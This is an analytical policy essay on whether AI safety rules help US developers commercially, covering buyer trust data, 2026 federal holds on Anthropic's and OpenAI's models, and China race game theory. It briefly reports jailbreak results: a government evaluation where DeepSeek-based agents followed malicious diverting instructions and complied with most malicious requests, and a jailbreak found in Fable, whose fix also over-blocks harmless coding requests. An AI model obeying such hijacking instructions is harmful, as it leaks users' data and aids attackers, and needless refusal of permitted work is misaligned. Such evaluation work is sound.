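Porter and van der Linde want regulators to promise that a standard will stay in place for about five years, so that companies invest in meeting it instead of lobbying against it. But five years is far too long to keep the same AI test. Congress could keep the goals, deadlines and limits on the government's power unchanged for five years and let technical staff update the tests. This would also fit Porter and van der Linde's advice to set outcomes and let companies decide how to reach them.

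They add that a country's rules should be slightly ahead of other countries' rules, and similar in kind. Germany required recycling early, and its companies gained a lead in packaging that sold well once customers elsewhere wanted it. The American Superfund law created expertise in cleaning up toxic waste sites, but this is of little use abroad if no other country requires a comparable cleanup. American frontier AI laws do fairly well by this standard, since they share their main measures with the EU's code of practice. A company that learns to meet one set of rules has done much of the work needed to meet the other.

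Fixed costs are harder to reduce through better drafting. Stern found that small companies were less likely to be the first into a new device market, perhaps because they can't afford to wait for approval. An exemption protects small companies only until they reach its size threshold, which is where French companies stop growing. Rules could instead phase in duties as a developer grows, or have CAISI run the expensive tests at public expense. A mid-sized challenger would then face much the same scrutiny as Google without building its own testing department.

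Even a rule that is clear and cheap to follow adds little commercial value if customers can already judge the product themselves. The best evidence comes from coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold arteries open. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared the American and European markets between 2004 and 2013. The FDA required proof that a stent worked, often through large clinical trials, while European certifiers checked only safety. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

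Some stents on sale in Europe were also going through American trials, so they could be compared with stents that were not. Doctors were about equally unsure of both groups at first. As the trials went on, European doctors used the tested stents more, and their use became steadier. Neither change happened with the other stents, so doctors apparently learned from the trials and learned almost nothing from using the products. Grennan and Town estimate that Europe could have raised the total benefit to buyers and sellers by 5% to 8% by requiring at least six more months of testing. They could not distinguish the American policy from the best possible one, even after counting the losses from delay.

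This is the best evidence for the argument from Akerlof's market for lemons, because skilled buyers learned something from testing that they couldn't find out for themselves. It applies most directly to AI used in medicine or finance, where customers care whether the product works but may not notice occasional errors. It has little relevance to tests of whether an AI can help someone make biological weapons, because those tests mainly protect people other than the buyer.

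European doctors learned so little from using stents partly because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and how the patient did afterward. Grennan and Town calculate that if such records were as informative as trials and cost nothing, total benefits would rise by 19%. Many AI systems already record what they do, so collecting evidence after release should be easier for AI than it was for stents. Incident reports and shared records could replace some of the testing before release for ordinary errors, but they are a poor substitute for it when a single failure could kill thousands of people.

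## Whether buyers reward safer AI

European doctors used a stent more often as American trials produced evidence that it worked. The argument that safety rules would help American companies sell AI depends on customers behaving similarly, by choosing a model or paying more for it because someone has checked its safety. If customers choose mostly on price and quality, safety rules might still be worth having but wouldn't win American companies much business.

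### Public distrust and rising use

Americans overwhelmingly tell pollsters that they want AI rules. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from September, 91% called it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 24% had much trust in them. In an October poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly less than half felt that way about competing with China.

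These polls are good evidence of how people might vote but poor evidence of what they would buy. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a weapon gains almost nothing by switching to a safer chatbot, because the terrorists can keep using the less safe one. That person can reasonably support a law that covers every developer while using whichever chatbot is cheapest.

Many Americans use AI despite distrusting it. TechSpot reports that in an earlier Quinnipiac poll, from March 2026, 76% of Americans trusted AI hardly ever or only some of the time. Only 27% had never used it, down from 33% a year before. Since the other 73% had used it, at least 49% of Americans must have used AI without trusting it much.

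Businesses have behaved similarly. Wilson put the share of American businesses using AI at 5% in 2024. By late 2026 it had reached about a quarter, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, but adoption clearly grew several times over without a federal safety law, though it might have grown faster with one. About three-quarters of businesses still don't use AI, and some of them may be waiting for better assurance.

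The best data on why people stay away from AI come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In the survey, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with safeguards such as accuracy checks or human override. Of the eight safeguards in the survey, the right to keep one's data out of the system ranked highest, at 86%, and assurance by an independent third party ranked lowest, at 74%. The accounting firm KPMG, which could earn money from AI audits, helped fund the study, but the University of Melbourne researchers worked independently.

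The respondents' behavior gives less support to the idea that assurance would bring in many new users. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% in 2022 to 67% in 2024, while trust in AI fell meaningfully in ten of those countries. Across all 47 countries, 27% of employees never used AI at work. Only 12% of them gave distrust as a reason, and 58% said AI wasn't helpful or necessary for their job. Distrust therefore helped keep about 3% of all employees from using AI at work.

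Distrust is a bigger obstacle in the United States, one of several rich countries where 15% to 20% of non-users cited it. If 35% of American employees never use AI at work, which is the average for rich countries, then distrust affects 5% to 7% of the workforce. A law that makes people trust AI more could therefore gain some new users, but fairly few. The law would also have to become widely known, and 83% of respondents knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country.

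People in emerging economies trust AI more at work (63%, against 45% in rich countries) and also use it more. Supporters of the trust argument can cite this as evidence that trust leads to use, but use may instead lead to trust. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. Of those who used Anthropic's Claude, 76% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 41% of those who knew of it but didn't use it. Some of that gap exists because people who distrust a product stop using it, but experience with the product probably explains some of it too.

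Distrust may affect what people use AI for more than whether they use it. A nurse might let a chatbot draft an email but not check the dose of a drug, and a survey would count that nurse as a user either way. If better evidence of reliability persuaded hospitals to use AI to check doses too, the economic gain could be large even if the number of users didn't change.

### Experiments with labels and rules

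Regulatory approval seems to make patients more willing to use medical AI. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Patients chose between pairs of labels that differed in eight kinds of information. Four of these made a clear difference: regulatory approval, high accuracy, review by the patient's doctor, and an advantage over ordinary care. Each raised the likelihood that patients would accept the device by 13.3% to 17.9%.

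The patients also rated some labels one at a time, and the same four kinds of information raised the odds of a more favorable answer about trust or use by 47% to 73%. For someone equally likely to say yes or no, a 73% increase in the odds would raise the chance of a yes from 50% to about 63%. That is a substantial effect for one line on a label, though patients may pay less attention to labels when a doctor is recommending a real device.

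Information about safety management had less influence. Every label promised either proactive or reactive auditing, so this result shows only that patients cared little which kind they got, not that they were indifferent to safety.

Managers reacted to regulation much less favorably. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to read about different proposed AI rules. Those who read about regulation placed more importance on safety, privacy and bias but were less willing to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethics, and less on training employees and buying AI software.

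The managers answered before ChatGPT existed, and many would probably be keener on AI today. Still, their answers are some of the most direct evidence against the claim that regulation increases adoption. They probably differed from Zhu's patients because they expected to do the paperwork themselves, whereas patients see a finished approval and do none of the work behind it. If so, rules that put the work on developers are more likely to increase adoption than application-level rules such as Colorado's.

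Customers will apparently pay for protection if they understand it and benefit from it themselves. Zou asked the same American users to choose between hypothetical subscription plans that differed in price and in how they handled data. From their choices, Zou estimated that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data wouldn't leak. The average bid was close to what the guarantee was worth, and people who used personalized AI bid more than that. No real auditor can offer such a guarantee, so buyers would probably pay less for an ordinary certificate.

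Both experiments were about privacy, which protects the buyer, so they are poor evidence of what customers would pay for tests of weapons risks, which mostly protect other people.

Better information may also do more to change which AI systems people use than whether they use AI at all. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experiment based on the market for lemons, in which participants decided whether to rely on AI systems whose quality they didn't know. They relied on AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Disclosing some information about the systems' quality helped them avoid the bad ones. But even participants with full information used AI less than they should have.

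This is encouraging for American companies if their models do better on whatever tests the government makes public, but less so if a Chinese developer can pass the same tests. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses research suggesting that trust labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little for those at either extreme. OpenAI and Google may gain little from a label because their names already reassure people. In Zou's survey, 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, and 60% said the same of Google's Gemini. A less familiar developer, American or foreign, could benefit more.

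### The spread of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that gave buyers good reason to worry. In its tests, AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

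Businesses should care about the first result even if they ignore the second, because a hijacked agent can leak the company's own data. But the use of Chinese models kept growing. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. The paper puts their share of usage among the top models there at about 61% in 2026.

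The growth suggests that an official warning has little effect on developers who want a cheap, capable model. Some may have responded by switching from DeepSeek to another Chinese model, which would leave the Chinese total unchanged. Others may have added their own safeguards. Foreign developers may also have dismissed the evaluation because it came from a government that wants them to buy American products.

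The 61% figure covers only traffic through OpenRouter, not the whole AI market. OpenRouter makes it easy to compare models and switch, so it attracts developers who shop around on price. A large bank is more likely to sign a contract with OpenAI or buy access through Microsoft or Amazon. OpenRouter's figures exclude that traffic, along with conversations in the ChatGPT app. They also exclude companies that download Qwen and run it on their own computers, which creates an error in the other direction.

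OpenRouter's traffic figures also measure tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, rather than dollars. If Chinese models handled 61% of the tokens and American models 39%, but the American models cost ten times as much per token, the Chinese models would earn only about 14% of the revenue. This fits Chan's finding that Chinese models lead in downloads while American companies earn far more.

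American consumers have hardly moved to DeepSeek's own service. In Zou's survey, 9.7% of AI users had tried DeepSeek in the previous month, but it was the main assistant for only 0.6%, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. Distrust of China may be one reason. Another may be that ChatGPT and Gemini have free versions, so Chinese models lack the price advantage with consumers that they have with developers.

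There is also little evidence that American consumers reward AI companies for being trusted. When Zou asked people to rank assistants by trust, Claude beat ChatGPT by 59% to 41% and Gemini by 66% to 34%, but only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant. Its share of coding tasks was 33%, but that is more likely because it is good at coding than because coders are unusually worried about safety.

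### Governments as customers

Several foreign governments have chosen Chinese models for projects of national importance. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Singapore's national AI model now builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and so does the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think. Rio de Janeiro's city government released a Qwen-based model in June 2026, two days after the US government cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

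A government that uses an open-weight model can have its own engineers test it, adapt it to local languages and run it on domestic computers, and no foreign official can switch it off. An American safety certificate provides none of these benefits. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, warns that blocking foreign customers sends their demand to competitors. For a ministry that expects to depend on a model for years, secure access may well matter more than the result of a safety test.

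Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred the Chinese AI DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, mainly because they worried that sensitive data could reach the Chinese government. An audit of the model's behavior wouldn't have removed that worry. The bans help American companies, but American developers gained this advantage without any new safety rules at home.

In Europe, regulators may matter more than customers. Michael Daniel, a White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, says American rules are too weak for American AI to win broad adoption there, according to CyberScoop's *Critics warn America’s ‘move fast’ AI strategy*. The article's main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. After Grok produced sexualized images of real people, including children, regulators opened investigations and several countries threatened to ban or restrict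 it. A company can lose access to a market this way. But the American frontier laws wouldn't have prevented this scandal, because they deal with catastrophes.

### Do high-stakes buyers pay for assurance?

Nguyen predicts a split between customers who want low prices and those who will pay for assurance. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar but more cautious prediction. It predicts that government and business customers will avoid risk more than consumers will. But it says that "good enough" AI could take a substantial share of the market, and that nobody yet knows how large that share will be.

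Ordinary business software offers some support for Nguyen. Large companies often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines how the supplier protects customers' data. Suppliers pay for these reports because they would otherwise lose sales. So businesses demand assurance when a supplier's failure would hurt them. They also get it without a law, as opponents of regulation would predict.

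Demand for assurance about AI itself seems weaker so far. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director who now advises companies, told a conference in February 2026 that only "a small amount of organizations" spend substantial money on AI security. One client's AI agent flooded customers with notifications, but the company couldn't turn it off without losing a critical service. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which supports independent certification, acknowledges that price, convenience, speed and brand still drive many purchases. It argues that a certificate has little commercial effect unless procurement, investment or regulatory decisions depend on it.

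Data on who pays for AI subscriptions are consistent with employers being more cautious than consumers, but they don't prove it. In Zou's survey, 20% of Microsoft Copilot's users had a plan that their employer or school paid for, compared with 11% of Claude's and 3% of Grok's. Employers may be avoiding Grok because of its scandals. However, users ranked Copilot below both ChatGPT and Gemini on trust, so employers probably choose it more because they already use Microsoft software than because they trust it.

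Even a cautious employer has limited control over which AI tools its staff use. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, while 42% used tools from their employer. Nearly half admitted to breaking company policy, for example by uploading customer information to a public chatbot. At organizations that had banned generative AI, 67% admitted to breaking policy.

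Insurers could strengthen demand by charging less to cover companies that use checked models, as both Nguyen and CNAS hope. Some have avoided the risk instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. A business with such an exclusion has more reason to worry about AI failures but gets no discount for buying a certified model.

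Nguyen is probably right that some buyers will pay for assurance, but buyers seem to divide less neatly than the plan suggests. Singapore's government is not a careless buyer looking only for a low price, and Airbnb relies on Qwen for customer service even though it handles millions of people's bookings. Cautious buyers can buy a closed model that an auditor has checked, or download an open one and check it themselves. American certificates are most useful to organizations that can't do their own testing, such as small hospitals and local governments.

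When a developer uses its best model only inside the company, no customers can press for that model to be safer. CNAS warns that internal use may be harder for outsiders to see and could create risks that governments struggle to manage. Market pressure for safety is therefore likely to be weakest in some of the situations that most worry supporters of frontier rules.

Even a small premium for safer AI could cover the cost of testing. Suppose American developers sell $100 billion of AI services a year, and a tenth of that comes from buyers who would pay 5% more for a checked model. The developers would earn an extra $500 million. Testing by 15 developers would cost $375 million at Alexander's figure, leaving a gain of $125 million. But by the earlier estimate, releasing one major model 30 days late could cost a single company $200 million, more than the whole industry's gain.

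## What the federal interventions of 2026 did to US developers

In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic's newest models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its own. It had no AI safety statute to rely on and never published the standard it applied. Both delays were fairly short, so the reaction to them is useful evidence of whether developers and customers object more to strict oversight or to the way officials exercise it.

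### An order that disclaimed licensing

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May but backed out, telling reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, PBS reports. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on June 2 allows 30 days.

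Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", who get it early to strengthen their defenses. The order sets no limit on how long this partner stage lasts, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* warns that a model might never be released beyond these partners.

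Participation is voluntary, and the order's section on frontier models doesn't authorize a mandatory license. But the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact and gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore still block a model under a different law, and it did so ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for cyber defense. Before the launch, Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

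At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Officials were worried because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, in Fable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. The worry is reasonable in principle. Anthropic itself says Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and if Fable's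 safeguards had failed, attackers could have done irreversible damage. Officials may also have known things they couldn't disclose.

But the public evidence for the order is thin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws Fable had found in Amazon's test. Amazon had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but Amazon and the government had the report and could check it.

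The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

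### OpenAI's limited release

The next intervention involved OpenAI. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies the next day. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

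OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said the company didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default" but saw it as the best path to a broad release within weeks. CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. A White House official denied giving permission, telling Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was formally right, since nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait. But Anthropic had reportedly resisted a request to pause and then lost two models within days of releasing them, so OpenAI could not safely assume that it could refuse without consequences.

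### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the end of July. It briefed selected companies on August 4 and told them it wouldn't publish the document. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, while companies that weren't invited didn't learn what was in it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) points out that companies may not volunteer for a review they know nothing about.

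Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework and related documents. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One of the three exemptions it cited for the framework protects classified information, though The Next Web had reported in August that the framework wasn't classified. In June, officials had also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarized.

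### What the delays cost

Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days late. At the rate in the earlier example, where a company loses $200 million from a 30-day delay, Fable's 19 days would cost about $127 million and GPT-5.6's 13 days about $87 million. These figures are only illustrations, but they are several times Alexander's $25 million estimate for a year of safety testing.

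Still, both delays were shorter than the 30 days in the executive order, and OpenAI's was a day shorter than the 14-day review that some in the industry had wanted. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) nevertheless describes some in the industry as wishing for a return to Biden-style regulation. This suggests that not knowing the rules bothered them more than the wait, although a company that has just lost a product would complain under any system.

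The directive also restricted work inside Anthropic, which no state frontier law does. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that a ban like this locks most engineers at the leading labs out of their own best models, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. That probably overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers have become US citizens. But even if only a quarter of the staff were foreign nationals, losing access to the company's best model for 19 days would have slowed their research.

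The August framework could have a larger effect of this kind. Axios reports that it would limit employees' access to a model during the 30-day review. If engineers couldn't use a finished model to build the next one until the review ended, each model would add about a month to the delay. The effect is probably much smaller, because officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which engineers would already have been using for some time. The limit may also only require the company to log who uses the model. Researchers could check what it requires if the government published the seven pages.

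The interventions burden American developers of closed models but not their cheapest competitors. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government, which Chinese developers have little reason to care about. A published law could easily have the same gap, so the gap results from the United States acting alone rather than from secrecy.

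### Foreign customers and rival developers

Critics say the directive did its worst damage abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three announcements that followed it and say none was a coincidence. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and promised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro published its Qwen-based model a day later. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

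The directive came too late to have caused anyone to build these models. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 a.m. on June 13, Beijing time, and by Graylin and Rosenwasser's account Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that same day. Training a large model takes months, and even a city government adapting Qwen would need more than a weekend. At most, the directive affected when the three released their models and how they advertised them. Sakana's slogan was almost certainly a response to American controls, and it shows that at least one rival expected customers to worry about them.

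It is harder to say whether customers left. Chinese open models had been gaining users rapidly since late 2024, well before the directive. Graylin and Rosenwasser don't give figures for the weeks just before and after June 12, which are the minimum needed to show that this growth sped up. A better test would compare foreign and American customers. Both lost Fable for 19 days, but only the foreign customers learned that Washington might cut them off because of their nationality. If foreign spending on American models then grew more slowly than American spending, lost trust would be a likely reason. Moonshot's release of K3 in July would complicate this comparison, because foreign customers might have switched to it faster than American ones even without the directive.

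There are still good reasons to expect some loss. Contracts for business software often promise 99.9% availability, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. Fable's customers lost access without warning for more than two weeks. Few would have had to stop work, because they could use Anthropic's older models, but a foreign bank now has a reason to pay for a second supplier every year in case it happens again. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. This is a new cost even for companies that the government never targeted.

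The directive also undercut the administration's program to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser, told Axios's *AI+ Government* (2026) that the program's strategy was "no longer relevant to decision makers" in the government. At the G7 summit that week, there was much talk of depending less on American technology. But according to Axios, foreign leaders also knew they couldn't rely only on homegrown models while the best ones were American. That limits how many customers will leave while the American lead lasts.

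### Why both sides cite the episode

People who disagree about safety rules describe these events in nearly the same way. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the result an involuntary licensing regime. Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a license.

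The Center for American Progress is more worried about favoritism. It says a president could secretly approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened. But according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and a federal judge had concluded that the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk" was an unconstitutional abuse of power. When officials then withdraw that company's products without giving specific reasons, it is natural to suspect their motives, even if they acted in good faith.

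Opponents of regulation see the interventions as a warning about what officials do once they can block a model. Stratfor, a geopolitical risk firm, said in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic on June 30, the day Stratfor published the assessment, so the restrictions ended sooner than they had seemed likely to.

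Supporters of regulation see the interventions as a result of not having a proper law. Anthropic said the directive fell short of the transparent statutory process it wants for blocking unsafe models. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. An article in Just Security argues that the June order already creates much of what a mandatory system would need, particularly a test for when a model becomes dangerous.

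The two sides are comparing the interventions with different alternatives. They look purely harmful compared with a government that leaves developers alone, but like a badly run version of something useful compared with a review under published rules. The second comparison seems more realistic. The administration came into office promising to stay out of the industry's way, and it abandoned that promise within a year and a half, once a model was good enough at hacking to frighten it. A future government facing a more dangerous model is unlikely to wait longer before intervening.

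Not every statute would be an improvement, however. If Congress created a new review but left the export control power unchanged, developers could pass the review and still lose their model, much as Anthropic did after weeks of testing with the government. The FRONTIER Act's limit on other federal powers would close that gap.

### Discretionary orders compared with published rules

The events of 2026 don't fully separate the effect of strictness from the effect of discretion, because the strict measures were all discretionary and the published rules, such as California's law, were mild. The FRONTIER Act shows what a strict published rule might look like, though nobody has tried it.

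| | June 12 directive | Executive order and framework | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for holding back a model | Unspecified security concern | None; formally voluntary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Can outsiders read the standard? | No | No | Yes |
| Time limit | None announced | 30 days, then an open-ended partner stage | 45 days, then 90, unless renewed |
| Appeal | Very limited | No enforceable rights | Challenge in court |

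The clearest advantage of published rules is predictability. A developer that knows the test can run it months before launch, fix any failures, and tell customers when to expect the model. Similarly, Stern found that medical devices won approval faster once the FDA published objective guidelines. But the FRONTIER Act's standard, "imminent catastrophic risk," is also vague, so the act would need detailed guidance before it gave developers much certainty.

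The right to appeal matters too, but it would have been of limited help to Anthropic. The 2018 export control statute exempts most decisions under it from ordinary court review, so the company would probably have needed a constitutional claim to challenge the suspension. Even if Anthropic had had a full right of appeal, a court might well have taken longer to rule than the 19 days it took the company to negotiate Fable's return. Court review is more useful against a suspension lasting months, and officials who expect to defend a decision before a judge have more reason to check their evidence first.

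Secrecy also weakens the commercial case for oversight. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argues that testing should give the public a second opinion on the developer's safety claims. A secret review can't do this, because the public doesn't know who the evaluators are or what they looked for. American developers therefore pay for a review but get no certificate they can show to a hospital or a foreign ministry.

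It also favors large companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview, and that a coalition of left and right wants the framework published. A startup that hopes to build a frontier model next year can't design it to meet a standard that only its larger competitors have seen. Vance's warning that safety rules protect incumbents applies more strongly to secret rules than to public ones.

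The government has good reasons for some secrecy. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn new techniques. But it could keep the test questions secret and still publish the definition of a covered model, the deadlines and the way to contest a result. Londoño proposes roughly this division. Officials also need to act quickly when they learn of a new danger, but a statute can allow that through an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

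Published rules could nevertheless delay developers more than the government's case-by-case interventions did in 2026. A mandatory 30-day review of every frontier model would delay sales by up to 120 days a year for a company with four annual releases, whereas the GPT-5.6 request delayed OpenAI's sales by 13 days. Developers might still prefer the mandatory review because much of it could overlap with their own testing and they could plan for it, unlike a letter that arrives on a Friday evening and takes effect immediately.

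## How China responds when the United States adopts or rejects safety rules

The federal interventions of 2026 delayed American developers but not Chinese ones, and opponents of safety rules expect an American law to do the same. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes how the argument usually goes in conversation: the United States should slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't. Alvin Graylin, a technology researcher at Stanford, calls this argument "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

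Graylin is too confident, because the United States has never tried slowing down. But there is evidence about whether Chinese developers could keep up their pace without American models to learn from, how Beijing regulates its own companies, and how it reacted when American executives proposed a slowdown.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of why rivals might neglect safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

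Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams compete, µ and e are both 1, and nobody knows how capable either team is. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. That adds s points to its expected payoff, because winning benefits the team only if its AI works. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and a disaster is now one point more likely in those cases, which subtracts half a point. The team therefore gains by cutting safety whenever s is above 0.5. Both teams cut until s reaches 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50% without improving either team's chance of winning.

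The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for a few other cases:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more relative to cutting corners (a higher µ). Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, and, surprisingly, so does information about how capable each team is. When all teams have that information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity (e), so a leader with a close rival takes very few precautions.

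This result would be only a weak argument against making companies publish what their models can do, because developers already advertise their models' abilities, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other. It better supports people who want a long American lead so that the United States can be careful without falling behind.

The model's least realistic assumption is that one team wins everything. Every team in the model also chooses its own level of safety, so the model can't show what happens when a government sets a minimum for some teams but not others.

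### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose the United States and China can each hold back or race. Each number measures how good an outcome is for the United States, and China's payoffs are the mirror image.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **US races** | 4 (prisoner's dilemma) or 2 (stag hunt) | 1 |

Suppose a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and less than 1 if it holds back alone. The United States and China then each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither country can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless someone can enforce it.

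If racing alone is worth only 2, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it fears the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase hares alone. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. At 60%, holding back is worth 1.8 on average and racing 1.6.

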